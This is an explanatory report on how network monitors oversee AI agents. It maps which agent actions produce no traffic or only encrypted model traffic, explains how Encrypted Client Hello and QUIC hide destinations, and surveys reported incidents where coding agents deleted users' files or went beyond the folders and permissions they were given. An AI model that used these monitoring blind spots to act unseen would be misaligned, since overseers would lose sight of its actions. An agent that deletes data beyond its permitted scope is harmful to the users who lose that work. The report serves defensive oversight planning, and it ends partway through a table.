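# What network monitoring of AI agents cannot see, and what decrypting their traffic costs

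## What a network monitor records about an agent

A network monitor is any device or service that records or inspects traffic between a computer and other machines. Organisations have long used network monitors to find faults and intrusions, and many now also use them to oversee AI agents. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. It runs a command or edits a file, reads the result and decides what to do next. The machine on which those actions happen, such as a laptop, server or container host, is called the endpoint. A monitor captures evidence of an agent's actions only when they produce traffic between the endpoint and other machines. The amount of evidence depends on how the agent works, where the monitor sits and how much of the traffic is encrypted.

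### The agent loop

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into a language model that reasons, a framework that executes tools, and a control loop that manages prompts, tool calls and state. The framework and the loop, which developers often call the harness, are ordinary software that runs on the endpoint, while the model can run elsewhere.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's machine. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request, and sends it to the model in an HTTP request. The reply streams back and contains either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call. A tool call is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments.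 The harness has to extract it from the reply and execute it, as the programmer Simon Willison explains. The harness then adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. One request from the user can set off hundreds of these rounds.

Whether the loop appears on the network depends on where the model runs. Commercial agents usually send their prompts to a provider's servers, directly or through a company that resells access to many providers' models. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of unapproved agents on company laptops, lists these routes as well as local runtimes such as Ollama, which serve a downloaded model to other programs on the same machine without producing external traffic. An organisation can also host a model on its own server, in which case the prompts cross only the internal network.

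When an agent uses a remote model, every round produces network traffic. Even if a tool only reads a local file, the agent sends the file's contents to the provider in the next prompt. In January 2026, Codex was resending the whole conversation with each request, so its uploads grew during a session until the harness replaced the history with a condensed version.

### From a tool call to a packet

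Bolin's example is a call to Codex's shell tool with the command `cat README.md`, which prints a file. The harness reads the call and starts a new process (a running program). A process can reach the disk or the network card only by making a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. On Linux, one system call (`execve`) starts the program and another opens the file. The process copies the text back to the harness and exits. No packet leaves the machine until the harness sends the file's text to the model.

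A command that downloads a web page starts the same way, with the same tool and a new process, so the type of tool call doesn't distinguish the two cases. This time the process looks up the site's address and makes the `connect` system call, and the kernel builds packets and hands them to the network interface.

Some tools do not run on the endpoint. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded agents' traffic alongside logs of their actions. One trace comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, working with a DeepSeek model. When the agent searched the web, almost all the traffic ran between the endpoint and the model's servers, because Claude Code leaves the search to the provider. When it fetched a specific page, new lookups and download connections appeared. A log with no connection to a website is therefore weak evidence that the agent never received text from it.

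The 3,114 runs in the same dataset produced 276,417 two-way flows, or about 89 a run. Runs that built software and similar artefacts averaged about 17 annotated steps and 40 flows, while question-answering runs averaged 9 steps and 88 flows. The building runs moved about four times as many bytes, despite having fewer flows. Neither flow count nor byte count is a good proxy for how much an agent did on its machine.

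### Where the monitor can sit

The monitoring position nearest the agent is the endpoint's own network interface, where a capture program can copy every packet sent or received, including packets to neighbouring machines in the same office. It misses exchanges between two programs on the same machine, because these take an internal loopback path that bypasses the interface. Packets also have no field identifying the process that sent them. On a laptop, the capture program shares an operating system with the agent, which affects how far anyone can trust its output.

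A cloud provider can record traffic at a virtual machine's network interface from outside the machine. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers this as VPC Flow Logs. AWS's *Flow log limitations* lists traffic that is never logged, including queries to Amazon's own DNS server and requests for instance metadata, the information a virtual machine reads about itself. AWS may also skip records when it runs short of capacity. Its separate service for copying whole packets has some of the same gaps. AWS's *Traffic Mirroring limitations* lists instance metadata, address assignment and time synchronisation among the traffic that the service cannot copy.

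A monitor at a container's exit solves much of the attribution problem. A container is an isolated set of processes that usually has its own network interface. If it holds a single agent, everything that crosses the interface belongs to that agent or to programs the agent started. Li and colleagues separated runs in this way, giving each its own network namespace (a private set of interfaces and addresses within one operating system) so that simultaneous runs did not mix. The monitor cannot record what happens inside the container or what the host machine does outside it.

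A single device at the organisation's boundary can record traffic from every machine behind it, but it loses detail. It misses traffic between machines inside the network, which does not cross the boundary. If a router replaces internal addresses with a shared public one, a monitor on the router's outer side cannot tell the machines apart. Canale and Soulis add that a boundary device records a connection to a model provider but not the process that made it, so an approved application and an unapproved script that call the same provider look identical. They also note that laptops spend much of their time on other networks.

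A cloud gateway partly solves that last difficulty. A small client program on each laptop forwards traffic to the gateway, an inspection service on the internet, so coverage continues when the laptop is taken home. The gateway covers only the traffic that the client forwards. Such gateways typically recognise services by matching traffic against a catalogue. Microsoft's catalogue has more than 31,000 applications, but Canale and Soulis quote Microsoft's statement that it cannot discover an application missing from the list.

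### Flow records, lookups and handshakes

Most network logs consist of flow records, which summarise packets without keeping their contents. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013) defines a flow as a set of packets that pass an observation point during a time interval and share certain properties, traditionally the source address, destination address, source port, destination port and transport protocol. Packets that match on all five belong to one direction of one connection, so an ordinary exchange between client and server produces two flows unless the software pairs them.

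A hypothetical record for one flow reads "192.0.2.17 port 51522 to 203.0.113.80 port 443, TCP, 48 packets, 61,204 bytes, 14:02:07 to 14:02:31". An auditor can learn from it that a machine sent about 60 kilobytes to some address over what was probably an encrypted web connection. The record does not include the name of the site, the program that opened the connection or any of the content it sent. Some devices count only a sample of packets, so a short connection can be missing from the log. Cloud providers have begun to add more context. Since June 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Virtual Private Cloud (VPC) Flow Logs introduces additional metadata* (2026), a record can include the tags a customer has put on its virtual machines, which link traffic to a workload but not to a process.

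A monitor usually has to get a site's name from the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names into addresses. *DNS Privacy Considerations* (Wicinski, 2021) describes how a lookup works. The endpoint sends the full name to a recursive resolver, a server that many organisations run themselves. If the resolver has no stored answer, it queries one of the internet's root servers, which refers it to the servers for the ending, such as .com, and those refer it to the servers for the site's own domain. The resolver then returns the address to the endpoint.

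DNS queries are most useful to a monitor between the endpoint and the resolver. Beyond the resolver, they carry the resolver's address instead of the endpoint's, and the resolver sends no query for a name it has recently cached. DNS traffic can also take a different path from the connection that follows it, so a device that records the connection may never receive the lookup. When Wicinski wrote in 2021, endpoints sent almost all of these queries unencrypted, but encrypted DNS was spreading in browsers and mobile devices. Even when a query is readable, its flow record contains only the resolver's address and a byte count, so finding the name requires a packet capture or the resolver's query log.

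Once the endpoint has an address, it opens a connection and begins a TLS handshake. TLS is the protocol that encrypts most internet traffic and lets a client check a server's identity. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, by Rescorla, describes a handshake in which each side sends one unencrypted message before encryption begins. The table shows the full sequence, from lookup to data, for a monitor that does not decrypt traffic.

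| Step | What passes | Readable on the way? |
|---|---|---|
| DNS query and answer | The site's name, then its address | Yes, unless the endpoint uses encrypted DNS |
| Opening the connection | Both addresses and both port numbers | Yes |
| ClientHello, from the client | A random number, the TLS versions and ciphers on offer, key material, usually the server name | Yes |
| ServerHello, from the server | The chosen version and cipher, key material | Yes |
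| Rest of the handshake | The server's certificate, a signature that proves ownership of it, a final integrity check | No |
| Application data | The prompt, the model's reply, a web page, a file | No, though its approximate length and timing are measurable |

The client and server use the two opening messages to compute shared keys. An observer who copies both messages cannot compute the same keys, because each side keeps part of its key material secret. The previous version, TLS 1.2, sent the certificate unencrypted, and some monitors used it to identify sites. Version 1.3 encrypts the certificate but, by itself, still leaves the server name in the ClientHello readable. Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, in *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, call this name "perhaps the most sensitive information left unencrypted", and their extension to TLS encrypts it as well.

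### The case for watching at the network

One argument for network monitoring is that a single device at the boundary covers every machine behind it, including machines missing from the inventory and machines on which the organisation cannot install software. Endpoint tools also miss some activity. The Windows detector that Canale and Soulis built could not observe processes inside virtual machines or containers from the host, but any traffic those processes send outside still has to cross the network.

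The stronger argument is that a network log is independent of the machine the agent runs on. An agent acts with the rights of the user who runs it, so if that user is an administrator, the agent can in principle stop a recorder on the same machine or alter its files. Canale and Soulis concede this point for human users, writing that an endpoint detector "cannot win against a determined local administrator", and they leave that case out of their design. A network log avoids this problem because another machine makes it. In the IPFIX design, an exporting device sends its flow records to a separate collector. According to AWS's *Logging IP traffic using VPC Flow Logs*, AWS collects its flow logs outside the path of the traffic and delivers them to a storage service. Software confined to the endpoint cannot edit either set of records.

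A network monitor's log is independent of the agent only if the agent is confined to the endpoint. If the endpoint holds credentials for the cloud account that stores the logs, the log is only as independent as the permissions on that account, so no identity that an agent can use should have permission to change or delete logs. Independence also protects only what the monitor recorded. A flow log that nobody on the endpoint can alter is still a list of addresses, times and byte counts.

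### Recording and blocking

Flow logging happens outside the path of the traffic, so it adds no delay but cannot stop anything. AWS groups packets over an interval of up to a minute on its current generation of virtual machines before it writes a record, so an analyst learns of a transfer after it has begun and often after it has finished.

A firewall sits in the path of network traffic and can drop packets. An early version of Codex CLI came with one for Linux. *OpenAI Codex CLI, how does it work?* describes a container whose set-up script allowed connections only to OpenAI's API. A rule at the container's exit applies to every process inside, so it covers more than Codex's own sandbox, which, Bolin writes, covers the shell tool and leaves tools from other suppliers to enforce their own limits. But the firewall rule restricts only where traffic can go. Any files the agent reads are still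 sent to the permitted address as part of its prompts, and the firewall doesn't record them unless someone has turned on logging.

Flow logs and firewalls of this kind don't read encrypted contents. To read them, an organisation needs TLS interception, which decrypts traffic in transit by replacing one encrypted connection with two, joined at an inspecting device. Data loss prevention (DLP) software looks for sensitive data leaving the organisation and blocks or reports it. Endpoint monitoring records processes, file changes and connections on the machine where they happen, so it can record the `cat` command that sent no packets.

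## List the agent's actions and mark those the network misses

Anyone who oversees agents through a network monitor needs to list what the agents do on their endpoints. They also need to mark each action by the traffic it causes at the monitor's location, for which three classes are enough.

Some actions cause no traffic at the monitor, such as when a test program queries a database on the same laptop. Others appear only in the model exchange, the encrypted conversation between the harness and a hosted model. When an agent edits a file, for example, the new text arrives in the model's reply and the harness writes it to disk. A monitor that does not decrypt traffic records only that the endpoint and the provider exchanged some bytes. The remaining actions, such as downloading a package or uploading code, open a separate connection to an address other than the model provider's.

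Many actions leave more than one kind of trace. When an agent installs a package, the command appears in its exchange with the model, and the installer connects to a package registry and unpacks the files on disk. The inventory should list each action under its most informative trace, which here is the connection, and note what that trace leaves out.

The class also depends on where the monitor sits, so an inventory made for one monitor has to be redone for another.

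### Files and processes

Almost every action a hosted model requests appears at least in the model exchange. But the exchange contains only the request and a report, while the action itself happens between them on the endpoint.

Reads and edits add text to the exchange, but a command of a few dozen characters can delete ten files or fifty thousand. The volume of the exchange depends on how much text the model reads and writes, and has no fixed relation to how much changes on the disk. An analyst who looks for damage by checking for unusual volumes will mostly find sessions with long documents.

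The file's location can change its class. If the file is on a shared network drive, the endpoint sends the deletion to the file server, and a monitor between them can record that connection. If the file is in a folder that a synchronisation program copies to cloud storage, the program sends the deletion to the cloud service over a connection that looks much like the others it opens all day.

The exchange contains even less about processes than about files. One shell command can start a program that starts others, so a large build may involve hundreds of processes and print a single line at the end. The harness can return only the output it collected, so the model receives that line and no list of processes crosses the network. The harness also does work that the model never requested, such as loading its settings, saving the session's history and starting helper programs, and none of this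 has to appear in a prompt.

### Settings, scheduled jobs and credentials

A change to a setting is usually a small write to a file, so in network traffic it looks like any other edit. It can have much larger consequences, because other programs act on it. For instance, a shell's start-up file is a script that runs whenever the user opens a terminal, and a scheduled job is an entry that makes the operating system start a program at a set time. The inventory should list such changes separately from edits to a project's own files.

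Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that programs use to log in to services. If an agent reads a credential file with an ordinary file-reading tool, the model provider receives a copy of the credential in the next prompt. If the agent instead starts a program that loads the credential itself, the model may never receive it, and the read causes no traffic. To a monitor that does not decrypt traffic, the first read looks the same as reading a harmless file, and the second does not appear at all.

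When a program later uses the credential, the login often opens its own connection, but the flow record for that connection has the same fields as the record of a legitimate login. It is more practical to list every credential that the agent's user account can read and treat that list as the upper limit of what the agent may have read.

### Tools and other programs on the same machine

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect an agent to other software. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), MCP's development kits had recently passed 400 million downloads a month, a fourfold increase within the year.

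MCP calls the agent's side the client and the tool's side the server, but the server is often another program on the same machine. For this case, Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies that the client starts the server as a subprocess and communicates with it through standard input and standard output, the text channels that an operating system gives each program. To call a tool, the client writes one line of structured text, with the tool's name and arguments, to the server's input. The server runs the tool and writes the result as a line to its output, with an identifier that lets the client match it to the request. The operating system carries both lines between the processes without sending any packets, even over loopback. oneM2M's *Transport Protocol and Message Format*, from a standards body for connected devices, describes this as communication on the same machine "without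 network overhead".

A draft of the Model Context Protocol transport rules advises clients to support communication over standard input and output "whenever possible". The other standard option is HTTP, which allows the server to run on a different machine. The draft requires HTTP clients to copy the tool's name into a header, so a device with authorised access to the decrypted request can find the name without parsing the message body. Messages over standard input and output have no headers and don't pass through any network device.

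A network monitor can miss a tool call even when the call uses HTTP. When an HTTP tool server runs on the user's own machine, the draft advises that it accept connections only at 127.0.0.1, the address a machine uses to reach itself. This is good security practice because it keeps other machines from reaching the tool, but it also keeps the traffic on the loopback path, where a monitor outside the machine cannot record it.

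A local tool can still cause external traffic. For example, a server that looks up support tickets in a cloud service receives the agent's request through standard input, then contacts the service over the internet. The inventory should therefore record both how the agent reaches each tool and what the tool itself connects to. The server's own log is also worth checking. MCP lets a server write log messages to a separate channel, standard error, but the client can capture, forward or ignore them, so whether they are kept depends on the harness.

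A network monitor also misses traffic between an agent and other programs on the same machine, such as a local database, a development web server or a browser the agent controls. This is true even though these programs use ordinary network protocols, with addresses and port numbers. Traffic between containers on one host crosses a virtual network inside that host, so a monitor at a container's exit can record it, but a monitor outside the host cannot.

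### Effects that arrive later

A local change can cause traffic after the agent has finished. Suppose an agent schedules a job that fetches currency exchange rates every night. Adding the job is a short write to disk, and the endpoint contacts the exchange-rate service only when the job runs. The monitor records that connection, but nothing in the record links it to the agent. A library the agent installed can have the same effect when another program loads it, perhaps weeks later.

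Delays of this kind are a familiar problem in supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that other people install. *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Tan, Brierley and colleagues, 2026) reproduced seven such attacks on Windows, Linux and container systems and collected 11 types of record. In one attack, the harmful package replaced files and altered start-up settings to keep itself running. Tests that run a single package in isolation do not capture these later steps. The study identifies three recurring failures in reconstructing the attacks: missing phases, ambiguous evidence and breaks in attribution.

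For an agent's ordinary changes, the attribution problem is fairly easy to fix by giving each lasting change its own inventory entry, which lists the program that will act on it and the connection to expect. An analyst who finds the nightly connection can then trace it to a session. Without the entry, the analyst finds a working job but can't tell from the network log who owns it.

### A coding session, action by action

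The table applies the three classes to a hypothetical session. A developer asks an agent to fix a failing date test in a web application. The agent uses a hosted model, the monitor copies packets at the laptop's network interface, and nobody decrypts the traffic.

| Action | Class | What the monitor's record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The harness loads its settings and starts a local MCP server | No traffic | Both steps |
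| The agent lists the project and reads two source files | Model exchange only | Which files, and what they contain |
| It searches the project for a function name | Model exchange only | The search term, the matches and the files searched |
| It runs the test suite | Model exchange only | The command, its printed summary, the processes it started and their temporary files |
| The tests query a database on the laptop | No traffic | The queries and the rows returned |
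| The agent asks the local MCP server for the layout of a database table | Model exchange only | The request, the answer and the server's own activity |
| It edits a source file | Model exchange only | The new text and the state of the file afterwards |
| It installs a missing package from a public registry | Own connection | The package's name and contents |
| The package's install script compiles a component | No traffic | The compiler processes and the files they wrote |
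| The application starts and loads a database password from a file | No traffic | The read and the password |
| The agent deletes the old build folder | Model exchange only | The command and the files it removed |
| It adds a nightly job to download time-zone data | Model exchange only | The job, and its link to later connections |
| It sends the finished code to an external code host | Own connection | Which files changed, and how |

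Four of the 13 actions cause no traffic, seven appear only in the model exchange, and two open a connection of their own. An analyst could work out from the log that someone on this laptop used a hosted model and probably worked on software, but could not tell whether the agent edited one file or a hundred, or whether it deleted the right folder.

The proportions depend on the task and on where the monitor is placed. An agent that gathers information from dozens of websites would make many more connections of its own. If the code host were inside the organisation, a monitor at the boundary would miss the last action as well.

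Decryption would make the requests and reports readable for the seven actions in the model exchange. It would not reveal the database queries, the compiler processes or the reading of the password, because these never entered the exchange.

### When the model runs on the device

The model exchange crosses the network only because the model runs on another machine. If the model runs on the laptop, the seven actions in the middle class cause no traffic either, and 11 of the 13 actions in the example are invisible to the monitor. The other two, the package download and the code upload, look like the work of a person at a keyboard.

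Even when encrypted, traffic to a hosted model shows that an agent may be active, when it started and roughly how long it worked. With a local model, the monitor loses this evidence too. A laptop with no connections to any model provider may still be running an agent, so checking traffic against a list of provider addresses will not find every agent. Decrypting traffic at the boundary does not help either, because that traffic contains no prompts.

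Local models have been good enough to call tools since at least August 2025, when OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a downloadable model designed for tool use. It runs in about 16 gigabytes of memory, which a well-equipped laptop has, so a device in late 2026 could do at least this much. The release does not show how well a local model handles long tasks. This matters to the organisation because a weaker model may make more mistakes on the actions the network misses.

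Network monitoring may detect the model's download. A model with 20 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about 10 gigabytes, and a download of that size is conspicuous in a flow log. But the download happens once, possibly months before the first session and possibly on a home network. A software inventory of the endpoint is a better way to find model files and the programs that run them.

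For a monitor at the organisation's boundary, a model on the organisation's own server has the same effect as a model on the device.

### Files that agents have deleted

Coding agents have deleted or damaged local files in many published cases. Most of the reports come from users, in forum posts that journalists and security companies later covered.

In September 2026, Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, according to Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026), in one of the more detailed cases. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that a developer working on software for analysing past stock-option data had told the agent to copy the files it needed, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the 11 repair tasks went without trouble. The last involved rebuilding a test copy of the project, and this copy contained 614 Windows folders that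 were really pointers to the developer's working files. These pointers are called junctions (SC Media UK, *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*).

During the clean-up, the agent failed to recognise the pointers and followed them. It deleted about 55,550 files, of which some 7,300 were meant to be deleted and 48,218 belonged to the working environment. It also damaged the project's Git repository, which keeps earlier versions of files. Git could still list thousands of file names, but the stored contents and history needed to restore them were gone. The developer found out because the agent told him to stop and read its message.

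The deletion happened entirely on one machine, at roughly 500 files a second. A monitor outside that machine would have recorded encrypted traffic to the model provider before and after the deletion. The whole event would have spanned two or three one-minute intervals in a flow log.

Several other losses came from confusion over the home directory, the folder that holds a user's personal files. In July 2026 OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux described a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 had deleted files (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most commonly, the user had given Codex full access without a sandbox. The model tried to set up a temporary folder by redefining the variable that stores the home directory's location, then deleted the home directory by mistake. Docker, which sells container software, describes a similar loss in a bug report of November 2025. Claude Code had accidentally created a folder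 named "~", which shells use as an abbreviation for the home directory. When the agent tried to remove the folder, the shell read the name as the abbreviation and deleted the home directory instead.

Similar reports continued through the summer. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes a model that mistook the home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it. Another developer lost 700 gigabytes while testing safeguards against deletion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*.

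Some users lost whole drives. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that Antigravity, Google's coding agent, had erased the D: drive of a photographer in Greece who was building a tool to sort his pictures. The command bypassed the recycle bin. In what appears to be the same case, TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* says the user had asked the agent to clear the project's cache. *CRITICAL BUG*, a user's post on Google's own forum, describes losing a C: drive, including Windows, in July 2026.

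In *Critical incident*, a post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user reports that the agent went outside the project folder, changed system paths, deleted stored Windows credentials and damaged installed programs, and that the Documents folder was also lost. A network log would not list changes like these to settings and credentials.

Agents have also deleted important files during office work. Docker reports that the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, to tidy his wife's desktop and gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files. It deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs, between 15,000 and 27,000 files. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the professor also lost a year of lecture notes. The CyberSec Guru, a small security site,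 reports that the Mythic Society in Bengaluru lost more than five years of records of inscriptions and coins to a coding agent in July 2026.

In the accounts that explain how the user learned of the damage, the user either got a message from the agent or noticed that files were missing. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), a user describes working normally until the project suddenly appeared empty. Files on the desktop and in other projects had also been deleted. A user is much less likely to notice one missing file in a folder that nobody opens for months than a loss this large, so the published cases probably leave out most small losses.

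Adversa AI, a security company, describes a Cursor user whose agent wiped his computer in June 2025 during a routine software migration. He had set the agent to run commands without his approval. Attempts to recover files from the disk mostly failed, but he got some of his work back from copies on Google Drive and GitHub.

The reports show that an agent can destroy years of work with a short command to a local disk, often while trying to do what the user asked. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without damage, and people who lose a drive are far more likely to write about it than people who don't. They also don't prove that any organisation's network monitor failed, since many of the victims were individuals who probably had none.

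### How many attack techniques appear in network data

A defender can check an inventory of ordinary actions against a much larger list of hostile ones. The American research organisation MITRE publishes such a list, called ATT&CK, which sorts attackers' methods into tactics (goals such as stealing data) and techniques (ways to reach those goals). For years ATT&CK also listed the kinds of data a defender could use to detect each technique.

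*Current Challenges of Cyber Threat and Vulnerability Identification Using Public Enumerations* (Sadlek, Čeleda and Tovarňák, 2022) counts these entries in version 10.1 of the catalogue for enterprise systems, which had 707 techniques and sub-techniques.

| Data source | Techniques | Share of 707 |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | 256 | 36% |
| Processes | 253 | 36% |
| Files | 192 | 27% |
| Network traffic | 131 | 19% |
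| Windows Registry (system settings) | 69 | 10% |
| Application logs | 55 | 8% |
| Modules (code libraries that programs load) | 50 | 7% |

The rows overlap because one technique can have several data sources, so adding them up would count some techniques more than once. The other 576 techniques may not all show up on the endpoint, since many had no data source at all. About twice as many techniques were linked to process data as to network data.

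In the same analysis, the 131 techniques covered 13 of the catalogue's 14 tactics, so a network monitor has some chance of catching an attacker at nearly every stage, even if it misses most of the individual methods. ExtraHop makes a similar argument. It accepts that a large percentage of ATT&CK's methods require visibility into files and processes on individual endpoints, but says that many crucial ones, especially late in an attack, are easier to detect on the network. Because ExtraHop sells network monitoring, its concession is more credible than its claim.

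*Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of the energy sector, classed a higher share of techniques, 94 of 274 (34%), as detectable on the network. Its method was generous, because a program counted any technique whose listed data sources contained a word such as "network", "packet" or "protocol". It also used a different set of techniques and considered industrial control systems, where both operators and attackers send commands to equipment over a network. Both studies counted labels and did not test whether a monitor would detect anything.

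The 2022 count is now hard to update. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), version 18 of ATT&CK retired the old data sources and introduced detection strategies, which describe how to find a technique by combining several kinds of record. The catalogue has also changed, and *AutoSUT* (2026) found 691 active enterprise techniques in version 18.1.

Counting the detection strategies that mention network traffic would overstate what a network monitor can see. MITRE's *Network Traffic Content* (2021, last revised November 2026) mixes enterprise techniques with those for mobile phones and industrial equipment. It also includes records made on the endpoint, such as a Windows log that links each connection to the process that opened it. A monitor elsewhere on the network can't see that link. One strategy on the page covers changes to a shell's start-up settings, which are local writes. Network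 monitoring can help detect them only if a program later opens a connection.

ATT&CK is an imperfect guide to agents. It counts methods without weighting them by how often they are used, and it describes attackers, while the agents in the deletion cases were mostly carrying out a user's request badly. But the actions overlap, because agents work mainly by running commands, starting processes and changing files, which are the top three data sources in the table.

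Process and file records are also incomplete. In the supply-chain attacks that Tan and colleagues reproduced, the best single source of records recovered fewer than 40% of the expected attack steps. Combining two complementary sources recovered about 1.6 times as much, and the gain depended more on the choice of sources than on their number. An organisation that has only network logs would therefore probably gain more from adding process and file records than from adding a second network monitor.

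## What encrypted traffic shows without being decrypted

Encryption hides the contents of a connection but leaves most of its metadata readable, such as addresses, timing and volume. This metadata is good evidence of which services an endpoint used, but much weaker evidence of what an agent asked for or sent. Still, researchers have recently inferred more from it than most chatbot users would expect.

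### What each kind of metadata supports

| Metadata | What an analyst can infer | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses and ports | The network that hosts the service, and often the type of protocol | Which of several sites at that address the endpoint wanted |
| Volume | Roughly how much data went each way | What the data was, and how much of it was new |
| Timing and direction | When a session ran, and whether it was mostly upload or download | Whether a person, an agent or a scheduled job caused it |
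| Unencrypted DNS lookup | The name the endpoint looked up | Whether a connection followed |
| Server name in the ClientHello | The site the client wanted | The page, the account and the content |
| Client fingerprint | The software library that opened the connection | The program, the user and the purpose |

Volume is fairly exact, because encryption barely changes the size of a message. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, a Microsoft study of chatbot traffic, give the relation for modern TLS:

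size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

Here C is a small constant. With an overhead of 22 bytes, for example, a 4,000-byte message becomes a 4,022-byte record.

For agents, though, upload volume is a poor measure of how much information they have sent out. A harness may resend the whole conversation with each request, as Codex did. If the history has reached 200 kilobytes and the agent then reads a 2-kilobyte file, the next request carries about 202 kilobytes, of which 1% is new. An alert set at 100 kilobytes would go off at every round once the history passed that size, and would miss a short file of passwords sent in the first round of another session.

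Libraries differ in the TLS versions, ciphers and extensions they list in the ClientHello. Methods such as JA3 and JA4 condense these lists into a short code, the client fingerprint, which a monitor can look up. Canale and Soulis note that the fingerprint characterises the library that opened the connection. It can therefore suggest that a script rather than a browser contacted a model provider, but it can't identify the script, because unrelated programs often share a library. A library update can also change the fingerprint, so a list of known fingerprints needs regular maintenance.

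### One destination, many customers

Many organisations let agents contact only services on an approved list. Such a list restricts only the destination, as did the firewall rule in the early version of Codex CLI, and one destination can hold many customers' accounts.

Suppose a company keeps its source code on a public code host where one of its developers also has a personal project. Both projects share the host's server name and addresses. TLS encrypts the request path, which contains the project's name, and the login token, which identifies the account. If an agent uploads 300 kilobytes to the wrong project, the flow record looks the same as it would for the right one. Similarly, requests to a model provider go to the same place whether they use the company's API key or an employee's personal one, though the terms for keeping the data may differ.

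When a service gives each customer a separate subdomain, a readable server name identifies the customer. It does not show whether the wrong file was sent to the correct account. To check that, an organisation needs the service's audit log, a record made on the endpoint, or TLS interception.

### How Encrypted Client Hello works

The server name is the table's most specific field about the destination, and Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), a standard by Rescorla and colleagues published in March 2026, hides it.

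1. The company that runs the server facing the client publishes an encryption key, usually in a type of DNS record called HTTPS. The record also contains a public name, which belongs to that server and not to any particular site behind it.
2. The client looks up the site, receives the record and checks that it supports the algorithms on offer.
3. The client writes an inner ClientHello with the site's real name. It adds padding, so that the length of the message doesn't give away the length of the name, and encrypts the result with the published key.
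4. The client writes an outer ClientHello with harmless values in the sensitive fields, including the public name where the real one would normally go. It attaches the encrypted inner message as an extension and sends everything together.
5. If the server can decrypt the extension, the handshake continues with the inner message. The server may host the site itself or relay the connection to another server that does.
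6. If the server can't decrypt the extension, it completes the handshake with the outer message. The client sends no application data over that connection, but the server can supply a current key for another attempt.

A client that has no key for a site can send a dummy extension filled with random bytes, a practice called GREASE. This keeps network equipment from treating the extension as unusual, since a device that blocked every connection with the extension would also block a lot of ordinary traffic. A connection with a dummy extension still has the site's real name in the usual field, where a monitor can read it, so an analyst who counts extensions will overestimate how many names are hidden.

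When ECH succeeds, the monitor still records the server's address and the public name. How much these reveal depends on how many sites share them. Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues, in *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello*, found that more than a million domains at Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, can share one public name. Elsewhere, the groups sharing a name were much smaller, and some contained a single site whose public name was its real name. A few public names were misleading. Eight configurations gave google.com for servers on Amazon's network in Tokyo, so a monitor should check a public name against the owner of the address before trusting it.

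### Encrypted DNS and QUIC

ECH hides a site's name only if the client also encrypts the DNS lookup, because an ordinary lookup contains the same name. Endpoints can send lookups over HTTPS, TLS or QUIC, and a monitor between the endpoint and the resolver then records only a connection to the resolver. The resolver still receives the name, so an organisation that runs its own resolver has the names in its query log, except when a browser sends lookups to an outside resolver. *Encrypted Client Hello Is Coming* (Merlach, Trevisan and Giordano, 2025) notes that many networks still force users onto a local resolver and that network operators can often detect and block encrypted DNS.

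The resolver also affects whether clients receive ECH keys. On the university campus that Merlach and colleagues studied, requests for HTTPS records made up 7.89% of outgoing DNS queries, but only 3.8% of those requests got an answer. According to slides from the 125th meeting of the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, some domains, including nih.gov, never answer such requests. A client without a key falls back to sending a readable server name. It usually can't detect whether someone removed the key on the way, because only 15 of the 1.1 million ECH records that Hajda and colleagues found had the cryptographic signature that would reveal tampering.

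QUIC, the transport protocol that carries the latest version of HTTP, runs over UDP instead of TCP and has TLS 1.3 built in. It encrypts nearly all the transport fields that a monitor can read in a TCP connection, such as acknowledgements. *Measurement Study of Post-Quantum Readiness of Internet* (2026) found QUIC on 10,208 domains, or 31.89% of its sample.

QUIC doesn't hide the server name by itself. The client encrypts its first packets with keys that any observer can derive from the packet header, so a passive monitor can read the ClientHello, which contains the server name. Merlach and colleagues did this for 106 million connections. An organisation should check that its own monitor does the same, because a product that treats QUIC as generic UDP traffic misses the name.

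Sizes and timing also remain measurable. For *Exploring QUIC Dynamics*, Gahtan, Shahla and colleagues (2024) collected 100,000 QUIC traces by visiting websites with an automated Chrome browser from two home networks. When the web server was known, their model estimated the number of responses in a tenth of a second to within two about 97% of the time. That is easier than it sounds, because low counts were the most common and a constant guess of one is within two of any count from zero to three. The model also estimated the total number of responses in a whole trace to within three for 92.6% of traces, which is a more informative result.

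### How much traffic uses ECH

Published figures for ECH range from 0.06% to 59%, mainly because they measure different things. Corrata's *Living with ECH* (2025) uses data from billions of connections from iOS and Android devices running the company's security software. Merlach and colleagues recorded QUIC traffic leaving a campus with about 35,000 students. Hajda and colleagues scanned 13.4 million domains for ECH keys and then analysed usage statistics from the Firefox browser.

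| Source and period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
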